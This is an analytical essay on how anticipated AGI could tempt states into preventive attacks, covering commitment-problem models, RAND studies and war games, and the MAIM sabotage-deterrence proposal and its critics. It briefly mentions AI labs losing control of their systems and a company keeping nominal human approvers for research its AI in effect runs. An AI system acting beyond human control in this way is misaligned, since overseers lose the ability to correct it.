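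## Why a coming shift in power can tempt states to attack first

A government that expects a rival's AGI to leave it much weaker may consider attacking while it is still strong. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth and the shifts in power it causes. Some historians believe that German leaders wanted war in 1914 partly to stop Russia's rise. Because war is so destructive, both sides would seem to have strong reasons to negotiate, so political scientists have tried to explain why negotiation can fail even between sensible leaders.

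### The commitment problem

Suppose two states dispute a province, and both expect that a war would leave one of them with about three-quarters of it. Both would do better to divide it in that proportion now and avoid the deaths and destruction of a war. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why rational leaders might fail to reach such a bargain. They may have different information about who would win, and each has a reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one side will later want to break the bargain and nobody can force it to comply.

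A state that is about to become much stronger will struggle to convince its rival that it will show restraint later, even if its leaders are honest. It can promise, for example, not to use AGI to drive the rival out of a disputed sea. But once the state has AGI, the rival will be too weak to punish a breach, and the leaders who made the promise may have left office. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight before the change. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war in this way even when neither side is mistaken about anything.

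The danger of a preventive attack passes once power has shifted. Game Theory 101's online lesson *Preventive War* explains that the two states will then settle peacefully because war is destructive, but the terms may be very bad for the state that has declined. A state that expects to decline attacks early to avoid such a peace.

Rendall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments. It would have to do so before the shift in power, and the weaker state would have to trust that its rival's far more capable systems could not find a way around those commitments.

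### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the decision depends on the size of the shift and the losses from war. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps the prize for both. The declining state has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.2 chance in the second period, after its rival has built AGI. War reduces its payoff by 0.1 per period. If it fights now, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in each period, or 1.6 altogether.

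If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second, its rival needs to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, and it attacks even if its rival offers it the entire prize in the first period.

Both sides could do better than war. If the rising state would also lose 0.1 per period by fighting, the loss cancels out its 0.1 chance of winning, and it can expect to gain nothing from fighting now. So it would be willing to give the declining state 0.8 in each period, as much as that state would get from war, and keep 0.2. But in the second period it could safely cut the declining state's share to 0.1, so the declining state has no reason to believe the offer. If the declining state's chance of winning stayed at 0.9 in both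 periods, the rising state would have to keep giving it 0.8, and the two could live in peace.

A more expensive war changes the answer:

| Cost of war per period | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can yield | Better choice for the declining state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 | 1 + (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.1 | Fight |
| 0.4 | 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | Either |
| 0.5 | 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | Peace, if the rival concedes at least 0.8 |

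The zeros appear because, at these costs, fighting in the second period would be worse for the declining state than giving up the prize.

Real leaders would not know for certain that a shift was coming. Let *q* be the probability they assign to it. Suppose that without a shift the odds stay at 0.9, which would be worth 0.8 to them in the second period. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.1*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), or 1.8 − 0.7*q*. If war costs only 0.1 per period, attacking yields more than this once *q* exceeds about 0.29. A government could therefore have a rational motive to attack an AGI project that it thought would probably not change the balance of power. If war cost 0.5 per period, the government would keep the peace even if it were certain of the shift, provided that its rival conceded enough in the meantime.

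The example assumes that the two states agree on the odds, value both periods equally and care only about average results. It also assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, that the rising state will take all it can, and that each state acts as a single decision-maker. The last assumption fits the United States poorly, since private companies lead AI development there. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, still treats it as reasonable in some cases, because the US government would probably become more involved if China began sabotaging American projects.

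Nuclear weapons matter most to how destructive a war would be. A full nuclear war would do either side far more harm than almost any prize could justify, so between nuclear powers, the case in which war does little harm applies only to attacks that leaders believe they can keep limited.

### What would make an attack more likely

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They developed a framework of variables that create pressure for a preventive attack and used it to analyse three scenarios. Their conclusions are expert judgements based on this framework. The paper examines the political consequences of AGI without trying to predict whether it will arrive.

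Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from the study's final version: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available forms of attack, the costs of those attacks, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

In the worked example with the low cost of war, the declining state gains by attacking only if its chance of winning will fall below 0.7, so a modest decline does not give it reason to attack. Clark infers that the danger depends heavily on how fast AGI spreads through a state's economy and armed forces. If it spreads slowly, leaders of states that are behind may feel that they have time to catch up.

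An attack is also less tempting if it is unlikely to stop the rival for good. Bombing a data centre may only delay a rival that still has its researchers and algorithms. If the rival in the example recovered in time for the second period, the attacker would get 0.8 and then 0.1, or 0.9 in all, less than the 1.1 available from peace. To be worthwhile, the attack would need more than about a 29% chance of stopping the rival for good. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if AGI depends on huge amounts of computing power, so that an attacker could not halt development by hitting a few sites.

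A state's beliefs about its rival's intentions can matter as much as the rival's strength. If the declining state in the example trusted its rival to leave it 60% of the prize in the second period, peace could give it 1.6, as much as war would. Leaders who expect a stronger rival to live with them on tolerable terms have less reason to attack than leaders who expect it to destroy them.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Leaders who thought they could use force without starting a general war might then risk an attack.

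Even so, the study finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state with a monopoly can expect to decline relative to its rivals as they catch up, although a state without AGI has more to fear. The monopolist would also know what the technology can do, and AGI might make its attack easier and more effective. A state trying to stop a rival from building the first AGI would have to act on a forecast, probably against a rival that was already ahead. But a monopolist that expected an intelligence explosion to keep extending its lead would have little reason to attack.

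The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same main findings as the working paper but words them as a comparison of the likelihood of preventive attacks rather than preventive wars. Both versions describe the likelihood of war as "low", but an attack need not lead to a war, so the study gives less reassurance about a single limited strike.

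Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that people who advise governments may make a preventive attack more likely if they convince leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful, but will leave leaders unprepared if they say little. The usual answer is that one should always inform policymakers, but Clark doesn't think this fully solves the problem.

### Reasons for restraint

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that leaders would attack to prevent a shift in power. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail, since it is unclear whether hacking could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state, because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over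 an activity that looks harmless.

The first of these reasons for restraint is the least likely to last. Leaders who ignore superintelligence today may stop when AI produces results that matter to their own security services, as it did with the cryptographic discoveries of 2026. Disbelief can also lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

The risk of nuclear retaliation is a stronger reason not to attack, but Rendall and colleagues don't regard it as decisive. The United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed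 status already causes fear of war between China and the United States. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war even if no one had planned to attack a data centre.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND expects the shift in power to be too gradual to provoke an attack. Mazarr predicts that superintelligence will come through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to pass through testing and production. No single moment would then offer one state complete dominance. Writing in early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that the American or Chinese government disagreed. American officials assumed that they could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts did not see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

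The two parts of this prediction don't have equal support. Production delays are likely wherever a shift in power depends on new weapons, but the claim that AI will advance gradually is more doubtful now that forecasters expect automated AI researchers as early as 2027. Mazarr concedes that crossing one profound threshold could change this assessment, and that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality.

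*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory in a major war difficult. It concludes that preventive conflict should be unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers agree with this assessment. A government that disagreed might attack to stop a rival from gaining an advantage that AGI would not have provided.

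Governments have made comparable mistakes before. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the causes of war, moving first in a war very rarely brings a real advantage, but states often believe it brings a large one. That belief tempts a state to pre-empt, and in a crisis the temptation can reinforce the fear of long-term decline. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state fearing a disarming first strike might be quick to fire even if its fear was unjustified.

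### Whether speed or ambiguity is the greater danger

In the collection of essays by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which part of AGI development is most dangerous. Kreps fears a long period in which states know that AGI may be coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She bases her argument on the security dilemma as Robert Jervis described it, in which a state that arms to protect itself can make others feel less safe, especially if they can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. She compares such a period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

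Kreps thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because its progress is hard for rivals to measure, so she would prefer a faster and more open path to AGI. On that path, governments could observe test results and the scale of training even if companies kept their designs secret. AGI could then help prevent wars by simulating how a crisis might develop and warning leaders how a rival was likely to interpret a blockade or sanctions.

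Brundage sees speed itself as a danger. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build diplomatic and military contacts, but AI can transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. A government might then believe a point of no return was very near and attack on incomplete information. Brundage calls this a pre-emptive war, though strategists would call most of what he describes preventive. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate a clash before humans can intervene.

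Both essays rest on judgement, and they assume very different timelines. In 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Recent forecasts are much closer to his. If they are right, the dangerous interim Kreps describes will be short, but governments will also have little time to arrange the openness her argument depends on.

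Kreps admits that a state that is open about its progress may lose out to one that keeps its progress secret. The collection's editors think that much depends on whether competition will make transparency less likely. Competition already gives companies and governments good reasons for secrecy, since a published method is easier to copy and a data centre with a known purpose is easier to target.

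Better information would also leave the commitment problem unsolved. In the low-cost version of the worked example, a government that gave the shift a 20% chance would keep the peace, while one certain of it would attack. Openness would reassure a government that had overestimated its rival's progress, but it could provoke one that had underestimated it. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, on the geopolitical risks of a race to AGI, likewise suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but might also make leaders hesitate to take great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is.

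### Why states race in the first place

If states agreed to develop AGI slowly, they would have less reason to fear a sudden shift in power. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why they might race anyway. Countries in the model can speed up their own work but can't attack each other, so the model helps explain how a dangerous situation could arise but doesn't estimate the probability of war.

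Two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and get a benefit *A*. The other gets *B*, which is smaller if being first is an advantage. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

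A country that accelerates alone increases its expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to match the other's pace.

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so that accelerating alone gains a country 2 before the shared cost. If both countries go slowly, each can expect 6. If the shared cost is 1, either could get 7 by accelerating alone, but when both accelerate they get only 5 each. If the cost is 3, accelerating alone yields 5, so two countries that start slowly have no reason to change. But if both start fast, each gets 3 and would get only 1 by slowing down alone. Even governments that fully recognised the danger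 could therefore keep racing unless each was confident that the other would stop.

In another version of the model, AGI may arrive in any of a series of rounds, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. As long as the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared cost, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI comes closer. With the figures above, a shared cost of 1 and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable if it yields about 0.11 more per round in ordinary returns than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 1 more. Countries that can change pace between rounds can also punish a rival for accelerating, but only if they detect the acceleration.

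The model is simple, which makes its logic clear but limits what it can predict. It assumes that both countries have the same stakes and the same beliefs about the risks, which is hardly true of the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome could change if the countries' perceptions differed, or if the country that came second had an advantage from learning from the first.

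*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds hostile action to a similar model of the United States and China. In the simplest version, cooperation would give both countries the highest economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

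In the two RAND studies, repeating the game can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues but strengthens competition in Root's. The effect therefore depends heavily on the choice of rules and payoffs, and neither result is evidence of how the two governments would actually behave. Both studies find that cooperation becomes easier when the players give more weight to dangers they share.

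### What people did in crisis exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants played senior American officials advising the president, in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for government support after crossing a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

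The participants had to decide how far to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's claim. According to Girven, who described the exercises for RAND, even experienced policymakers struggled with the combined technical and geopolitical uncertainty. They debated what was slowing American companies down, and often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some also proposed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

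Participants' advice depended strongly on what they believed about AGI. Their views on the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but endanger stability with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

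This gives limited support to Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about AGI affect the pressure for aggressive action. The participants represented only the American side, and they were advising in a game whose consequences they would not have to live with. Being willing to consider destabilising measures is also very different from deciding to bomb a data centre.

Observations from an older role-playing exercise are broadly similar. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who, over four years, had run 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, in which players explore possible futures for AI. They reported that AI races had destabilising effects and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. These are facilitators' observations of a game whose designers chose the rules, so they can suggest how a race might go wrong but not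 how often one would.

Interviews avoid the artificiality of a game, but they record what people say rather than what they would do. For its 2026 paper, OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders and found deep uncertainty about the technology, which allowed for radically different and often incompatible views of future security. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis with very different ideas of what was at stake.

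They might also have little time to find out which was right. In Two Moonshots, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Much of the participants' advice depended on whether such an advantage would last, and they wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly.

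## Proposals to deter or stop a rival's AGI project, and the alternatives to them

The best-known plan for dealing with the temptation to attack a rival's AI project is to use the threat of attack as a deterrent. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states openly threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so that no state would find such a bid worth making. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

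Other writers favour making AI projects harder to attack, or persuading rivals to slow down together. Governments could not fully adopt all of these plans at once, because MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state would fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that controlled it could threaten every other country's survival, and a rival that lost control by rushing would endanger them all by accident. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises would not reassure anyone. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, which is another example of the commitment problem.

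MAIM is partly a prediction that states will sabotage such projects and partly a recommendation that they organise their threats of sabotage. Oscar Delaney of IAPS usefully separates the two, since a reader can accept either without the other. For example, someone might expect sabotage but think that announcing it in advance would make a war more likely.

The main trigger is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy rather than only assisting people. A recursion could cause an intelligence explosion, and so create a lead that nobody could close. Reaching AGI would not itself be the trigger, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat tied to a word as vague as "AGI" would not work.

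A state that saw a rival approaching a recursion would respond in steps. It would first spy on the rival's project. Next it might covertly sabotage the work, for example by corrupting calculations so that a model performed worse than it should and engineers lost weeks looking for the fault. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and finally to physical attacks on the data centres. Each step is supposed to show growing alarm and give the rival a chance to stop before the next.

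Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. They also describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and the supply chains for the best chips as so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Their case is stronger for a country with a few leading companies than for China, which has dozens of capable developers, so a saboteur would face many more targets.

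MAIM also includes measures to keep the threats from causing a war by mistake. States would tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage and how their responses might escalate. They would make their projects more transparent and develop ways to verify what rivals were doing, such as chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation. The simplest version needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect more stable versions to include verification and enforcement.

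Despite its name, MAIM works very differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it hides its weapons so that nobody can gain by destroying them first. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival's project succeeds, so the project has to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call such action pre-emption, though strategists would call most of it preventive. Because MAIM works differently, they reject the criticism that it fails to meet the conditions for nuclear deterrence. Their reply is fair, but it also means that the long peace between nuclear powers is little evidence that MAIM would work.

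### Whether anyone could see the trigger

A state can't reliably deter a recursion if it can't tell when one has started. Jason Ross Arnold, one of MAIM's critics, warned that AI projects are hard to observe and that a sudden jump in capability could surprise rivals. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues feared that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early.

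Hendrycks and Khoja accept that both problems make conflict more likely, but reply that the problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right about the source, but MAIM depends on observation more than other policies do, because under it states are meant to act on what they see.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has 100 large computing projects, of which 10 are recursions. An intelligence service that flags 90% of the recursions and 10% of the harmless projects will flag nine of each, so half of any sabotage will hit harmless projects. These errors cause needless conflict. They also weaken deterrence, because a rival gains less by holding back if it may be sabotaged anyway.

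Verification is the better answer. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be slow to let inspectors in without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one. This is plausible, and inspections would reduce false alarms, but until they were working governments would have to rely on spies, and would be most likely to attack by mistake. The reply therefore works much better for the cooperative version of MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for than for the version that would come first.

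### Whether the red lines are too vague

Several critics say that MAIM lacks clear red lines, or thresholds that would provoke sabotage if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is such a threshold, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, but the threat still seems to deter rivals. Laws that use imprecise words such as "reasonable" also influence behavior.

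This reply refutes the claim that all deterrence requires precision, but a recursion could be harder to recognize than a major cyberattack. If a cyberattack blacked out half of America, both governments would know that something serious had happened. A recursion would take place inside a company's computers, and the company might approach it gradually. AI already does much of the engineering at leading laboratories. A company could also keep a few employees to approve decisions that its AI systems had in effect already made, and claim that the research was not fully autonomous.

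Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks between governments to make the thresholds clearer, with early, mild sabotage as a warning if talks fail. Talks could help a good deal if they produced something measurable, such as a limit on the computing power that AI researchers may use without human review. Sabotage would be a much less reliable warning. A company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, and if it discovers the sabotage, its government may mistake the warning for an attack.

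### Whether sabotage would deter a determined racer

Rehman and his colleagues argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might not stop a state from pursuing superintelligence, because a state whose project is sabotaged loses much the same thing as one that gives its project up. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, likewise thinks that a state committed to the race would lose too little from sabotage to be deterred.

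Suppose a government values success at 100 and must spend 10 on the attempt, and that sabotage would destroy only the project. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%, so rivals can deter the government only if it expects their sabotage to work more than nine times in ten. If sabotage would also destroy data centres worth 20 that serve ordinary customers, the government needs a chance of success above 25%, so rivals can deter it if it expects sabotage to work more than three times in four. Heavier attacks deter better, but they are also more likely to start a war.

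These figures are also based on the assumption that giving up leaves a state no worse off than before. A state that expects its rival to go on and build superintelligence will see giving up as much worse, and will be harder to deter. MAIM therefore has to restrain both sides at about the same time.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race regardless of the response they describe, but they argue that MAIM would be useful even if one did. The racing state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also choose a safer method than a recursion, if a recursion was the activity most likely to provoke sabotage. And if it dismissed demands for transparency and negotiation, other states would have good evidence of its intentions.

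The reply shows that sabotage could slow a state racing to build AGI, but not that the threat of sabotage would deter it. The delay may still be very useful if the extra time goes into safety or diplomacy. But a state that has to keep carrying out its threats is fighting a campaign against its rival's AI industry, which gives each side more chances to misjudge the other. The evidence of hostile intent is also weaker than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, because a frightened state with no plans for conquest would protect its data centres too.

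### Whether there would be time

Abecassis also argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. That agrees with the range Yoshua Bengio reported, but nobody has observed a recursion, and a policy meant to prevent catastrophe has to allow for the fast cases too.

Even a few months may be too short for the gradual escalation that is supposed to make MAIM safe. Suppose a recursion takes four months, and a rival needs two months to notice it and another to agree on a response. The rival then has one month to try quiet sabotage and see whether it worked before escalating. Its leaders would be tempted to begin with the most destructive option. Preparing attacks in advance would save time, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military cyber units do this routinely.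 But a government that discovered such preparations in its own data centres might think an attack had already begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence, states could use the same transparency measures to set earlier red lines with wider safety margins. This is the best available response to the problem, and it largely accepts Abecassis's point. But earlier lines would forbid work that is further from any danger and more commercially valuable, so states would have less reason to respect them or to risk a conflict over them.

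Abecassis made these criticisms while examining what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. They imply that states would have to draw the line before a recursion, at a point outsiders could observe, and punish crossing it with something worse than the loss of the project. Governments would also need to understand the danger in time, and Abecassis, Delaney and Peter Wildeford all doubt that they would. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services spy on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low, and that many American analysts already know these arguments. Their reply holds for espionage and for preparing cyberattacks, but only political leaders can decide to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, and those leaders may not share their analysts' view.

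Critics also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", as Rehman and his colleagues put it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the real aggression and could count as an act of war. That last claim is a legal one and needs separate examination.

### What the CNAS report recommends

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, advises the United States, whereas MAIM is a proposal for all the major powers. The report goes less far than most of the press coverage suggested. Of its nine recommendations, the one that bears most directly on attacking China's AI programme is to "conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene". Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The others include keeping American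 technology from helping Chinese developers, tracking the inputs to AGI, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to succeeding, only that one has it, and both have it. Attacks are most tempting in the two middle phases. While one side is close, the other can still hope to stop AGI from existing, and an attack would be preventive. Once one side has AGI, the other would be attacking a working system whose owner might use it to retaliate. Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe exactly when AGI emerges. A president might then order an attack to stop a rival from getting AGI when the rival already has it.

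*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report's suggestion that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. If China were close to AGI or had reached it first, he thinks the government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the system. At an online event in September, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

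He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, the French technology site Developpez reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. Stokes also notes that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. Planners would have to choose targets and weapons while allowing for the chance of a general war. In a recent case of a state bombing data centres, Iran hit Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was at war at the time and neither host country had nuclear weapons.

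The headlines omitted most of these qualifications. Wilkins's headline kept the word "consider", but the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turned a case for planning into a call to attack. Wilkins also wrote that the CNAS report assumes AGI is inevitable, but the report imagines a world where AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it will arrive.

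Planning can still be provocative. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers. The Chinese news site Guancha took up his criticism in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* ("'Utterly reckless': US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres", 2026). Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argued that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere and that competition in technology is no reason for war. Guancha was not speaking for the Chinese government, but its article shows how an American planning exercise can look from China.

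Washington faces a further difficulty because the United States is ahead. Stokes has in mind a Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, but his reasoning about what a state that is behind might do applies today mainly to China. If a state may consider bombing a rival on the cusp of AGI, Chinese planners can apply the same rule to data centres in Virginia or Texas. An exercise would be more useful if it included a team playing the Chinese government, since participants in RAND's Two Moonshots games, the nearest precedent, played only American officials.

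Theft might be more stabilising than bombing, because a government that expects to copy its rival's AGI within months has less to fear from coming second and so less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Stokes argues that China's alleged theft of American technology would justify the United States in doing the same, but admits that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organised to gather technological secrets. A country that stole a model would also need enough chips to run it, and the developers might quickly improve on the stolen version.

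### Denial, punishment and reassurance

A state building AGI, by contrast, needs to keep others from attacking it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sets out three ways to avert such attacks. The state can make an attack unlikely to work (denial), threaten to harm the attacker in return (punishment), or make the rival less afraid of what will happen if it does nothing (reassurance).

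Denial, punishment and reassurance each change a different number in the worked example of a declining state. With a low cost of war, denial has to lower the chance of permanently stopping the rival to below about 29%. Punishment has to raise the cost of war from 0.1 to more than 0.4 per period. Reassurance has to convince the declining state that it will keep more than 60% of the prize after the shift. A combination could succeed with a smaller change in each number.

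An advantage of denial is that it does not depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat. A company can spread its work over several sites, keep copies of its models elsewhere and check more carefully for tampering. These measures take time and money, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to put a country at a serious disadvantage in the race. Denial can also undermine reassurance. If a country buries its data centres, even if only for safety, its rival may conclude that it is preparing to build superintelligence where nobody can interfere.

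The threat of punishment deters bombing better than it deters hacking. Everyone would know if missiles destroyed a data centre, and satellites might show where they came from. A corrupted training run could be an attack by any of several states, a criminal's work or an ordinary mistake, and a threat to retaliate is unlikely to deter an attacker whom the victim can't identify. Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAIM would work even if nobody could identify the saboteur. A state trying to protect its project therefore has reason to rely more on denial.

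Reassurance addresses a rival's fear directly, but it runs into the commitment problem: the leading state may not keep its promises once it is more powerful. That state could offer rivals access to its systems, a share of the profits or regular visits by inspectors. Offers that take effect before the shift in power are more credible than promises to be kept afterward, because a rival that already has the chips and models to keep up does not have to trust anyone to hand them over later.

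### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger have since developed a broader strategy that relies mainly on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) rejects the assumption that the United States must either win the race or stop it. It calls on the United States to make its AI industry better able to withstand disruption and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible.

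They draw on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers more stable. When bombers stood in the open on a few airfields, each side had reason to fear losing them in a surprise attack, and so to attack first. Hidden submarines and protected missiles reduced this pressure, because a government whose forces could survive an attack did not have to act on the first alarming report. Similarly, a United States that expected to survive China's arrival at AGI would have less reason to bomb Chinese data centres beforehand. China would also gain little by attacking the American AI industry if it could soon recover.

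The strategy doesn't require a government to know exactly when a rival has AGI or to get China's agreement, and much of the work would be worthwhile even if AGI never came. For example, replacing vulnerable encryption, as American agencies and companies are doing after the discoveries of 2026, protects a country's networks without giving rivals a new reason for fear.

Rideout is weak because it assumes that a state can keep up its defences as a rival's weapons improve. In the worked example, the declining state has no reason to attack if its chance of winning stays above 0.7, so its countermeasures need not match the rival completely. But if an intelligence explosion produced new weapons faster than anyone could build defences, the state might survive the first ones and still be defeated by those that followed. Rideout also does not change the pace of AI development. It could limit the damage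 if a company lost control of its AI, but it does little to prevent that loss of control.

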